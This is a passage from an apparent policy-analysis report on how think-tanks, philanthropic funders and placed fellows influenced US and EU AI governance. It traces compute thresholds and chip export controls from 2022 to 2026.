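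That April, Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed plan for licensing AI to several people in the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that eBay's founder set up. According to Politico, he said he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He also said that it was "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman explained that the document was not yet final. Circulating a draft is normal, but a staffer is likely to give a licensing proposal from a RAND scientist more attention than the same pages from a stranger, whether or not RAND has approved them.

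Other think-tanks separate the institution from its staff's opinions more formally. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which works on defence and foreign policy, says it takes no institutional positions. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny founded at Georgetown University in 2019, says it has complete discretion over its research and recommendations. These rules protect researchers from their employers and donors. They also let an individual use a respected institution's name when arguing for a policy, while the institution stays neutral.

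Experts' authority did impress some listeners. In September 2023 Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI. Mitt Romney, a Republican senator, said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The word "underscored" suggests that Romney was already frightened, and that the experts confirmed his belief as much as they created it.

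A think-tank can also lose authority when outsiders look at its connections. In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), the Foundation for Freedom Online, a group on the political right that campaigns against what it regards as government-backed censorship, attacks RAND and METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable general-purpose AI models, as part of a partisan class of "ostensibly neutral experts". It criticises RAND for taking federal money, which it says makes up more than half of RAND's funding, and connects AI safety to researchers who earlier worked on disinformation. Critical geopolitics began as a left-of-centre suspicion of conservative institutes that claimed to be impartial. Conservatives now make much the same argument about institutes they consider liberal.

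Medvetz's worry about independent scholars also applies to AI, where computing costs are an added reason for it. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published late that year. No university department can pay for that. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models. So when a committee wants a witness who has studied the latest systems closely, it often has to choose between company employees and people at non-profits that the companies have given access.

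### Placing people in government

The Horizon Institute for Public Service recruits people with technical knowledge, pays their salaries, and places them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think-tanks. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits do this. A full fellow gets $113,000 a year, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

A 2023 Politico investigation reported that Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. More than a dozen fellows were working on AI in Washington. The three senators leading Schumer's work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was preparing a plan to license AI developers, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other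 fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

Critics objected to both the money and the ideas. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the AI industry was inserting its staffers into Congress and called this a conflict of interest. That goes a little too far, since the money came from Open Philanthropy, a charity, not an AI company. But the charity had close ties to the industry. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, a leading AI company, and Open Philanthropy's senior official for AI governance sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz promised to put any returns back into philanthropy, and a spokesman for Open Philanthropy called the idea that it acted for financial gain "misguided".

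Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it played no active role in selecting fellows. But Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy promised ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview. The document supports the critics' view of whom the programme hoped to attract, but it also supports Horizon's claim that applicants did not have to share those beliefs.

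What the fellows did is harder to establish. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's said its biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI. A dozen fellows is a tiny number in a Congress with thousands of staff, although few of those staff worked on AI. The story grew as other outlets repeated it. In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, published in *Fortune* within days, Lazzaro (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence, even though Politico had taken some of its information from Horizon's own website. Lazzaro also noted, for comparison, that five big technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

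Horizon has since grown and worked with both parties. The *Washington Examiner* reported in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that by late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The *Examiner*, a conservative publication, disapproved, but it also reported that the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think-tank, had recruited from Horizon. Horizon's own profiles described one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee as "supporting export controls", and another, at the Commerce Department bureau that runs those controls, as researching whether they could reduce risks from AI and biology together. Both received offers to stay in government.

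These profiles are better evidence of influence than anything in the 2023 story, because they connect particular people to a particular policy. But the United States had already restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, when Horizon was only getting started, so the fellows were helping with an existing policy. The *Examiner* also pointed to Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers for the best chips. His office did not say whether the fellow helped draft it. A source close to Horizon told the *Examiner* that some fellows were sceptical of export controls and of effective altruism, and a few have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments.

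GovAI, a think-tank founded at Yale in 2016, reaches officials in a different way, by teaching them. On 13 November 2026 GovAI (2026) announced a permanent office in Washington and said it hoped to expand its American policy research team from five people to dozens. Three groups have finished its part-time course for people who already work in Congress, the executive branch and think-tanks, and a fourth was due to finish in December. It also took 13 fellows in autumn 2025 and 17 in summer 2026 for three months of full-time work meant to speed up their careers in AI policy. GovAI says it is doing this because Washington urgently needs more expert insight and talent.

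Hardly anyone disputes that government needs technical expertise. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had employed scientists to advise members. Politico found that both supporters and critics of Horizon attributed its network largely to the shortage of technical staff. Zwetsloot said that government would ideally have permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower it, and he hoped that programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. Peter Haas's theory would lead us to expect officials who lack technical staff to turn to outside experts.

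The shortage explains why an office accepts a free expert, but not why the expert comes from Horizon. Zwetsloot and Open Philanthropy pointed out that other organisations, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund technical fellows. The Association has sent scientists to Congress since the 1970s. But Horizon has given money to both organisations, including $240,000 to TechCongress, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which is based on tax filings. Those grants don't mean that Horizon controls the older programmes, but they do make them a less independent comparison.

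Hiring experts directly would not necessarily bring in different people, either. Transformer reported in 2025 that the head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's own testing body, was Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and then founded the non-profit from which METR grew. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them know one another. Burrell, who has a computer science degree herself, thinks governments should choose advisers with more varied backgrounds. She warns that technologists can use complexity as cover for making the decisions themselves. But a government that took her advice would still need someone who could judge a company's test results.

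### Who pays

The main organisations depend on different kinds of donor.

| Organisation | What it does | Known sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Research for government on security and much else | The federal government and philanthropy, including $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy in spring 2023 |
| CSET | Research on technology and security at Georgetown University | $97 million from Open Philanthropy in two grants by 2021; still its largest donor in 2023 |
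| CNAS | Defence and foreign-policy research | A mixture of companies, governments and foundations; several Open Philanthropy grants |
| GovAI | AI policy research, fellowships and courses | Philanthropy, including Open Philanthropy |
| Horizon | Fellowships in government and think-tanks | $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy at the start; $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna |
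| AI Now, Data & Society | Research on the present harms of AI and the power of companies | Mostly charitable foundations |
| Cato Institute, Mercatus Center, R Street Institute | Free-market research, mostly against new AI rules | Individuals, foundations and companies; the Koch family has been a major donor to Cato and Mercatus |
| Information Technology and Innovation Foundation | Research that favours rapid adoption of technology | Technology companies, among others |

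Coefficient Giving is still central to the field. It has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to organisations and researchers "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer's count in late 2025. The total is probably higher, because some grants are not public. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 overview for people seeking grants, has no figure for these.

Opponents give far larger figures. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, claimed that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. Pixel Envy, a technology blog, called the *New York Post*'s story about these figures deceptive. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and animal welfare, so a donor's total spending is a poor measure of its spending on AI.

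Groups that work on present harms have less money, but they are catching up. In 2023 Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that effective altruists were much better coordinated than the groups trying to interest Congress in AI's effects on civil rights, and had more money and influence. In October 2025 ten foundations launched Humanity AI, a shared fund, and committed $500 million to it over five years. The fund announced its first $18.1 million in grants in May 2026, including $3 million for Data & Society and $500,000 each for twelve other organisations. Griffin (2026) says in *Humanity AI's First $18M* that the fund apparently chose the recipients without a competition. If the foundations keep their commitment, they will spend about $100 million a year, close to what Coefficient Giving has been spending on public AI grants. But most of that money has yet to arrive,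 and an organisation that started hiring in 2019 has already had years to build relationships.

The camps overlap somewhat. The Omidyar Network belongs to Humanity AI, and some of its people were on Alstott's mailing list for the licensing plan. The Packard Foundation, also a member of Humanity AI, gave Horizon $75,000 in 2024.

Critics of these arrangements often ask for disclosure, which varies considerably. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025), a RAND working paper on electricity for AI, lists the donors to the centre that produced it, including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on existential risk. RAND says that donors have no influence on its findings. Horizon's recent funding is harder to trace because most of its 2024 grant money came through donor-advised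 funds, which let donors give without appearing in the recipient's filings. One fund gave $7.5 million and recorded the purpose as "health" in its filing, according to Grantable. The Secure AI Project, which promotes state AI safety laws, does not publish its donors, as the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* complains. The project's spokesman replied that it works with both parties and that the public overwhelmingly supports guardrails on AI. Several free-market institutes also keep donors' names private, usually arguing that donors have a right to privacy.

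By the autumn of 2026, one of the main attacks on AI safety groups concerned their funding. In September, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) claimed in the *Washington Examiner* that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI. One target was the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose fellowship pays for reporters to cover AI at established newsrooms. The *Examiner* had criticised the fellowship earlier, in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, and the center had replied that its fellows and their newsrooms had complete autonomy. The *Examiner* conceded that some of the fellows' stories described benefits of AI.

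In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) replied that industry insiders and political groups were promoting these exposés because they wanted AI left unregulated. Johnston also takes a side in this dispute, since he leads a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies. But he grants that many well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI, and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism. Both accounts can be true. A donor's motive, whether Moskovitz's or a technology company's, is a reason to check a claim about AI, but it does not settle whether the claim is correct.

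The most important objection to inferring influence from funding is that donors choose people who already agree with them. In 2020 Open Philanthropy funded Paul Scharre's work at CNAS, and he later supported licensing advanced AI. Either the grant influenced him or Open Philanthropy picked a researcher who was already moving towards that view. Comparing researchers' views before and after a grant with those of applicants who narrowly missed one would help to separate these explanations, but a list of donations doesn't include those views.

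If donors choose researchers who already agree with them, most of those researchers have not sold their opinions, but the money still matters. Suppose ten people have equally good ideas about AI policy and a donor funds the three it finds most convincing. Nobody has changed their mind, but those three now have offices in Washington, assistants, and time to answer a senator's questions by the next morning, while the other seven are busy teaching. Ó Tuathail and colleagues described this kind of sponsorship when they argued that powerful institutions back intellectuals who share their outlook. In AI policy, though, the sponsors are on different sides, and their outlook does not always determine the subject of the work they fund. The RAND paper on electricity, for example, was about how China and the Gulf states build infrastructure, not about extinction.

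### How closed the field is

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed, then a researcher at Princeton, noticed that a small group of people she kept meeting at AI events was about to become much better funded. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later imprisoned for fraud, had started a fund that paid for work on AI safety. Ahmed told Hendrix that some recipients were computer science professors who saw the money simply as a grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. She and her colleagues decided to study how such a community sustains itself and wins over outsiders. They published the result, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, in the journal *First Monday* in 2024.

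Their study analyses the community's practices at four sites. The first is the web forums and career-advice services through which newcomers learn which problems are important and which jobs to apply for. The others are forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, research papers on AI safety, and prize competitions, in which a sponsor pays outsiders to work on a question it sets. Each site supports the others. A student might read a forecast on a forum, take a career adviser's suggestion to work on safety, enter a competition, and later write papers that other forum members cite. Ahmed and her co-authors argue that these practices produce an epistemic community, whose members have since spread through companies, universities and policy organisations and so continue to influence how the world discusses AI.

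The study explains convincingly how people enter the field and why they tend to share assumptions, but it gives less evidence about their influence on government. It shows that members hold posts in policy organisations, but not that a law would have been different without them, and it does not trace a particular policy from a forum to a statute. It also defines an epistemic community more loosely than Haas, who requires a common policy aim as well as shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

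Ahmed has since interviewed people who work on aligning AI with human values. The Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025) announced a talk on the preliminary findings under the heading "epistemic monoculture", and raised the question of how policymakers came to treat a niche thought experiment about artificial general intelligence as inevitable.

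People inside the field have started to make similar complaints. The best example is Transformer's 2025 article on insularity. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, which counts against the view that donors dictate what their grantees say. The article describes a field whose members often publish on LessWrong, a web forum, instead of in journals, and who live, work and socialise together in a few cities. Researchers who want to join the more selective Alignment Forum have to earn the trust of existing members, even if they already work in alignment. Transformer argues that groupthink can be mistaken for truth under these conditions, and cites other researchers' warning that studies of "scheming" by AI systems could repeat the mistakes of scientists who thought they had taught apes to use language.

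Researchers can reasonably defend using the forums on grounds of speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Computer science reviewers are overworked, and some delegate their reviews to ChatGPT. The forums are free to read and often host detailed arguments within days. Critics of the field have also had to rely on one another for peer review. Burrell and her co-editor Jacob Metcalf told Hendrix that contributors to the journal issue containing Ahmed's study reviewed each other's papers, partly because such work had been hard to publish elsewhere.

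A better test is whether anyone outside the circle checks the results. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. A minister who relies on such a paper is therefore relying mostly on its authors. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations seriously. The sample is small, Navaie coded it alone, and he had no comparison group from the rest of AI research, where independent checks may be just as rare.

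In 2026 the debate moved from scientific quality to politics. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested that a technical community had warned of the danger before building a broad coalition that could turn public anxiety into political action. Medvetz would see this as a think-tank's usual weakness, since standing with officials and donors can bring a lot of influence in Washington without winning any voters.

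The field also does not always agree on what governments should do. In 2023, while Matheny and Scharre were recommending licences for advanced AI, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them because they looked like "picking winners". By the following year, Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* found leading members of the House doubtful about strict rules for frontier models. The Center for AI Safety had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, which would make it an ally of Anthropic by the loose standards of its critics. Yet on 18 November 2026, while Anthropic was preparing its first public share offering, the center published *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about. Both organisations believe advanced AI could escape human control, but they disagree about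 whether a company that believes this should be building it.

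## How computing power became the thing to regulate

Lists of donors and fellows show who was in a position to influence AI policy, but not whether anyone's advice ended up in a law. Finding out requires following a specific proposal from paper to statute. The best candidate is the idea that governments should control AI through computing power, which researchers call "compute". Between 2022 and 2026, officials and legislators wrote it into American export rules, a presidential order, a European regulation and the laws of two American states. There is good evidence that experts helped with some of these measures, but for others the evidence shows only that a paper came out first.

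### Why researchers proposed it

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives a full version of the argument. It starts from three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost and send them anywhere because they are information, but compute depends on chips, which are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship and install.

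"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" argues that compute has four properties that make it well suited to regulating AI. It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can keep chips from a buyer much more easily than it can recall a file. It is quantifiable, because chips and the operations they perform can be counted. The fourth property is that a few companies dominate its supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. A government that can control what these companies sell can therefore restrict almost anyone who wants to train a frontier model.

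The paper's 19 authors came from OpenAI, GovAI, Cambridge and a dozen other organizations, so OpenAI employees helped make the case for rules that would cover their own company. The paper also lists dangers of such rules, including threats to privacy and too much power in too few hands, and advises governments to leave small-scale computing alone. An appendix discusses the analogy between compute and uranium. Like calling Egypt Islamic or Western, the comparison brings certain policies to mind, here inspections and non-proliferation treaties.

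The paper appeared in February 2024, after the United States had already restricted chip sales and adopted a compute threshold, so it can't have caused either. But the idea is older. Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang as among the first to highlight the role of compute, in 2018. They take the phrase "AI triad", for the three inputs, from a 2020 paper by Ben Buchanan, who was then at CSET and later worked on chip controls in the White House.

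### What a threshold measures

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training above which legal duties apply to a model. One can estimate the amount from two numbers: the model's parameters, which are the values that training adjusts, and the tokens, or fragments of text, that it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. This gives a rule of thumb:

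training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. The largest version has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, and then by six, gives about 3.8 × 10^25 training operations. That is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25, but well under half the American threshold of 10^26.

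Meta used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, the training takes about ten weeks. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about six months on the same chips, or a month on a cluster of 100,000.

This calculation does not measure what the model can do. A model trained on poetry gets the same score as one trained on virology papers if the sizes match. The threshold is informative only because of scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve predictably with more training compute. The American order of 2023 made one exception for subject matter, setting a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

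### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Its Bureau of Industry and Security defined the chips by their processing speed and by how fast they exchange data with one another. Nvidia then designed chips for China with slower connections. A year later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route by removing connection speed as a criterion. A company that knows the exact threshold can design a product just below it, so compute is harder to control than the four properties make it look.

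Experts from think-tanks worked on this policy. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which draws on government records, Jason Matheny, who held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, brought in Buchanan from CSET, which Matheny had founded. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. The news site Semafor later called Buchanan one of the "key architects" of the chip restrictions. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

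Buchanan, who had written about compute as a source of national power, went on to help restrict it. The case for expert influence is stronger here than at most later steps. But he was a White House official by then, and many other people in Washington wanted the same thing. The Trump administration had already used export rules to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips. In March 2021 a commission that Congress had set up to study AI and national security, of which Matheny was also a member, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The proposal had several routes into the White House, so it's hard to say whether the rule would have looked different without CSET.

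### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Section 4 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set the first American compute threshold for models. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a company developing a model using more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government beforehand, report who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how it protected them, and share the results of safety tests.

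At an internal meeting that October, RAND's chief executive, Matheny, said its analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due from the White House the following week, the Washington Examiner reports. The export controls were probably the revised chip rule issued that month.

Other accounts differ on how much RAND did. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter to Matheny in which Ted Cruz, then its senior Republican, collected several of them. A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico had reported that Jeff Alstott and other RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. Cruz called RAND's role "outsized" and pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September.

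The match is weaker evidence of the testimony's influence than it looks, because the order was very long and was signed only 41 days later, so much of the drafting must have been under way when Alstott spoke. He had worked in the Biden White House and could have been recommending what he knew the administration planned to do, or what he had already advised it to do. Cruz opposed the order and used the letter to argue that the order's purpose was to restrict speech. RAND's part in the drafting doesn't support that claim, but the evidence that RAND took part holds even if Cruz is wrong about the purpose. RAND says it gave advice on the order, and Politico reported that it also wrote some of the text.

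The order required only reports, not the licensing that Matheny and Alstott wanted, partly because a president can't create a licensing system without Congress. It treated the 10^26 figure as provisional and told the Commerce Department to replace it with a better definition. It is unclear who chose the number. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper that Markus Anderljung of GovAI and many co-authors published in July 2023, had discussed using training compute to pick out the models to regulate. The method was therefore in circulation three months before the order, but the White House may not have taken it from the paper.

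The department had not got that far when President Trump repealed many of Biden's AI measures, including the order, within hours of returning to office in January 2025 (PBS, *Trump signs executive order*). Three days later he told officials to end all the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Pistillo and Villalobos noted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) that no known model had crossed 10^26 by February 2025, so the threshold had probably disappeared before it applied to anything on the market.

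### Europe, California and New York

The European Union settled on its own figure in December 2023, less than six weeks after Biden signed the order. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer then has to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal contained no such rules. Negotiators almost certainly knew about the American threshold, but it is unclear who proposed one ten times lower. The timing suggests that the American threshold influenced the European one, but the available evidence does not establish this.

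California's case is better documented. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that used the 10^26 threshold. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of its sponsors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security. He then asked three experts for advice: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who runs the Carnegie Endowment, a think-tank. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which they produced, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools".

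A new bill, SB 53, followed within months. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", an unusually direct link between experts and a statute. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. But the experts mainly contributed the emphasis on transparency, and the threshold came from the bill he had vetoed.

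SB 53 defines a frontier model by "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", a phrase taken from Biden's order. Federal officials had meant to replace that number, and the order had been revoked by the time the number became state law. Legislative drafters often copy definitions because companies argue less over ones they already know. An expert who influences the first text may therefore influence several later ones without lobbying anybody.

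New York adopted the figure too. Its governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act covers models above 10^26 operations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But legislators replaced the compute-based definition of large developers, which face the heaviest duties, with one based on revenue, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

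### From the diffusion rule to remote access

In its last days the Biden administration combined chip controls and model thresholds in one regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, sorted the world's countries into tiers with different access to American chips. It also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers had not published the weights), which it identified by a threshold of 10^26 training operations. The rule was published on 15 January 2025. Lennart Heim, a lead author on the 2024 compute paper, had by then moved to RAND and published a guide to the rule the same week. The guide's quick appearance suggests expertise, but it isn't evidence that he drafted the rule.

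Chip companies and friendly governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The next January it also relaxed an older restriction. The default had been to refuse licences to sell certain advanced chips to China, but under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would consider applications case by case.

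Ten months later, the same administration tightened the controls. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's offices in other countries, as guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) sets out. But a Chinese company could still rent time on somebody else's chips, for instance in a Malaysian data centre. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The rule also formally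 repeals most of the diffusion rule.

An H100 rates about 15,800 on this measure, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed above for Llama, 760 chips would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The export rule therefore applies far below the level at which California regulates a model. It also applies whether the customer uses the computing power to train a model or run one.

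In 2023, long before the rule, researchers at CSET and CNAS published options for controlling access to chips through the cloud. The early accounts of the rule, however, credit politicians and officials. The House had passed a remote-access bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, and The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported in late August that officials were preparing a rule. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the pressure that built in November over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to act against the company.

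The rule's authorship was unusual. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think-tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Here the think-tank expert was commenting from outside on a dispute between government departments.

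### What thresholds miss

The main technical objection to thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today, in two years it would take about 10^25 at the slow rate and less than 3 × 10^22 at the fast one. If a single consumer chip were ever enough to produce such an ability, control through compute would probably stop working.

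Existing thresholds also ignore the compute used to run a model after training, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found no regime that counts it. A developer can get better answers by letting a model reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. With either method, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24, according to the paper.

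Distillation causes a similar problem. A developer uses the output of a large model to train a small one, which then has many of the large model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. New York's original act covered models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost more than $5 million, as Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes. But applying this rule requires someone to know which model was distilled from which.

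Calling computing power "quantifiable" understates how hard it is even to count training operations. Sastry and colleagues wrote that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that regulators still relied on the companies' own figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

Defenders of thresholds concede most of this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and warns against basing high-stakes decisions on it directly. Defenders argue that a threshold only has to select the models that deserve a closer look. Regulators can calculate training compute before a model exists, whereas they can test the model's abilities only afterwards, and a threshold spares small companies that will never come near it. Efficiency gains also help the largest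 developers, who can combine better methods with more chips, so new abilities may still tend to appear first in models above the threshold.

Lawmakers can close some of the gaps. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that California includes the computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two kinds of further training, in the total. From 2027, the state's technology department must review the definition every year. The European Commission can change its figure without passing a new law.

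These replies work well for a reporting duty, because the government loses only some information if a model is missed. They are weaker when training above the threshold would be banned, as it would be under some proposed international agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such proposals. Four specify thresholds, and they would prohibit training at points ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The experts agree on what to count, but their views of how much is dangerous differ by a factor of a thousand.

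### Applying the four tests

Compute thresholds and chip controls both rest on the claim that compute is the right thing to control, but one does better on the tests than the other.

Thresholds partly pass the first test. The California committee's analysis defines frontier models by 10^26 operations without explaining why it uses that number or why it counts operations at all. But experts still tend to defend thresholds when they mention them, usually by admitting that they are imperfect. On the second test, SB 53's opponents won a higher revenue limit for large developers, lower penalties and the removal of independent audits, but the 10^26 figure stayed. One concession relied on it, by excluding models below the threshold from the bill. Newsom also changed his position, signing a law that singled out the largest models a year after he had objected to doing so.

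Thresholds fail the third test in Washington because the Trump administration dropped both federal ones, first the one in Biden's order and then the one in the diffusion rule. The voluntary scheme it created in June 2026 for vetting advanced models before release does not use a public count of operations. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticizes the scheme because outsiders cannot find out what the new threshold is or how officials set it. Thresholds also fail the fourth test, because alternatives are taken seriously. New York partly switched to revenue, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would define frontier AI by its performance on capability tests. People who draft frontier-model laws use compute thresholds out of habit, and they know the objections.

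Chip controls do better on the first test. In October 2022 the Commerce Department explained what it feared, including Chinese weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions and human rights abuses. In its November 2026 announcement, the department mostly took the restrictions for granted and said the new rule would stop companies from getting around them. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said more bluntly in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the best American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

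Many critics in Congress complain that the controls are too weak, which helps the controls pass the second test there. Chip companies are less consistent. In response to the November rule, Morrison Foerster advised them to comment on details such as the 12 million limit. But in 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the whole policy a failure and argued that it had pushed China to develop its own chips.

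The controls have also outlasted the administration that introduced them, although their strictness has varied. When asked about the delay over Megaspeed, Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said, "I understand both sides of it". He was treating the controls as an interest to weigh against trade and diplomacy. The licensing change of January 2026 also shows that supporters of selling China more chips can still win in the White House. The answer to the fourth test therefore depends on the audience. Moolenaar took one sentence to dismiss the idea of selling China the best chips, while the administration had been willing to consider individual sales.

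## The framing of AI as a race with China

The Biden and Trump administrations disagreed about which chips China should be able to buy, but both described AI as a race that the United States had to win. Politicians seldom spell this idea out. To work as a reason for policy, it needs at least four premises:

1. The United States and China are in the same contest.
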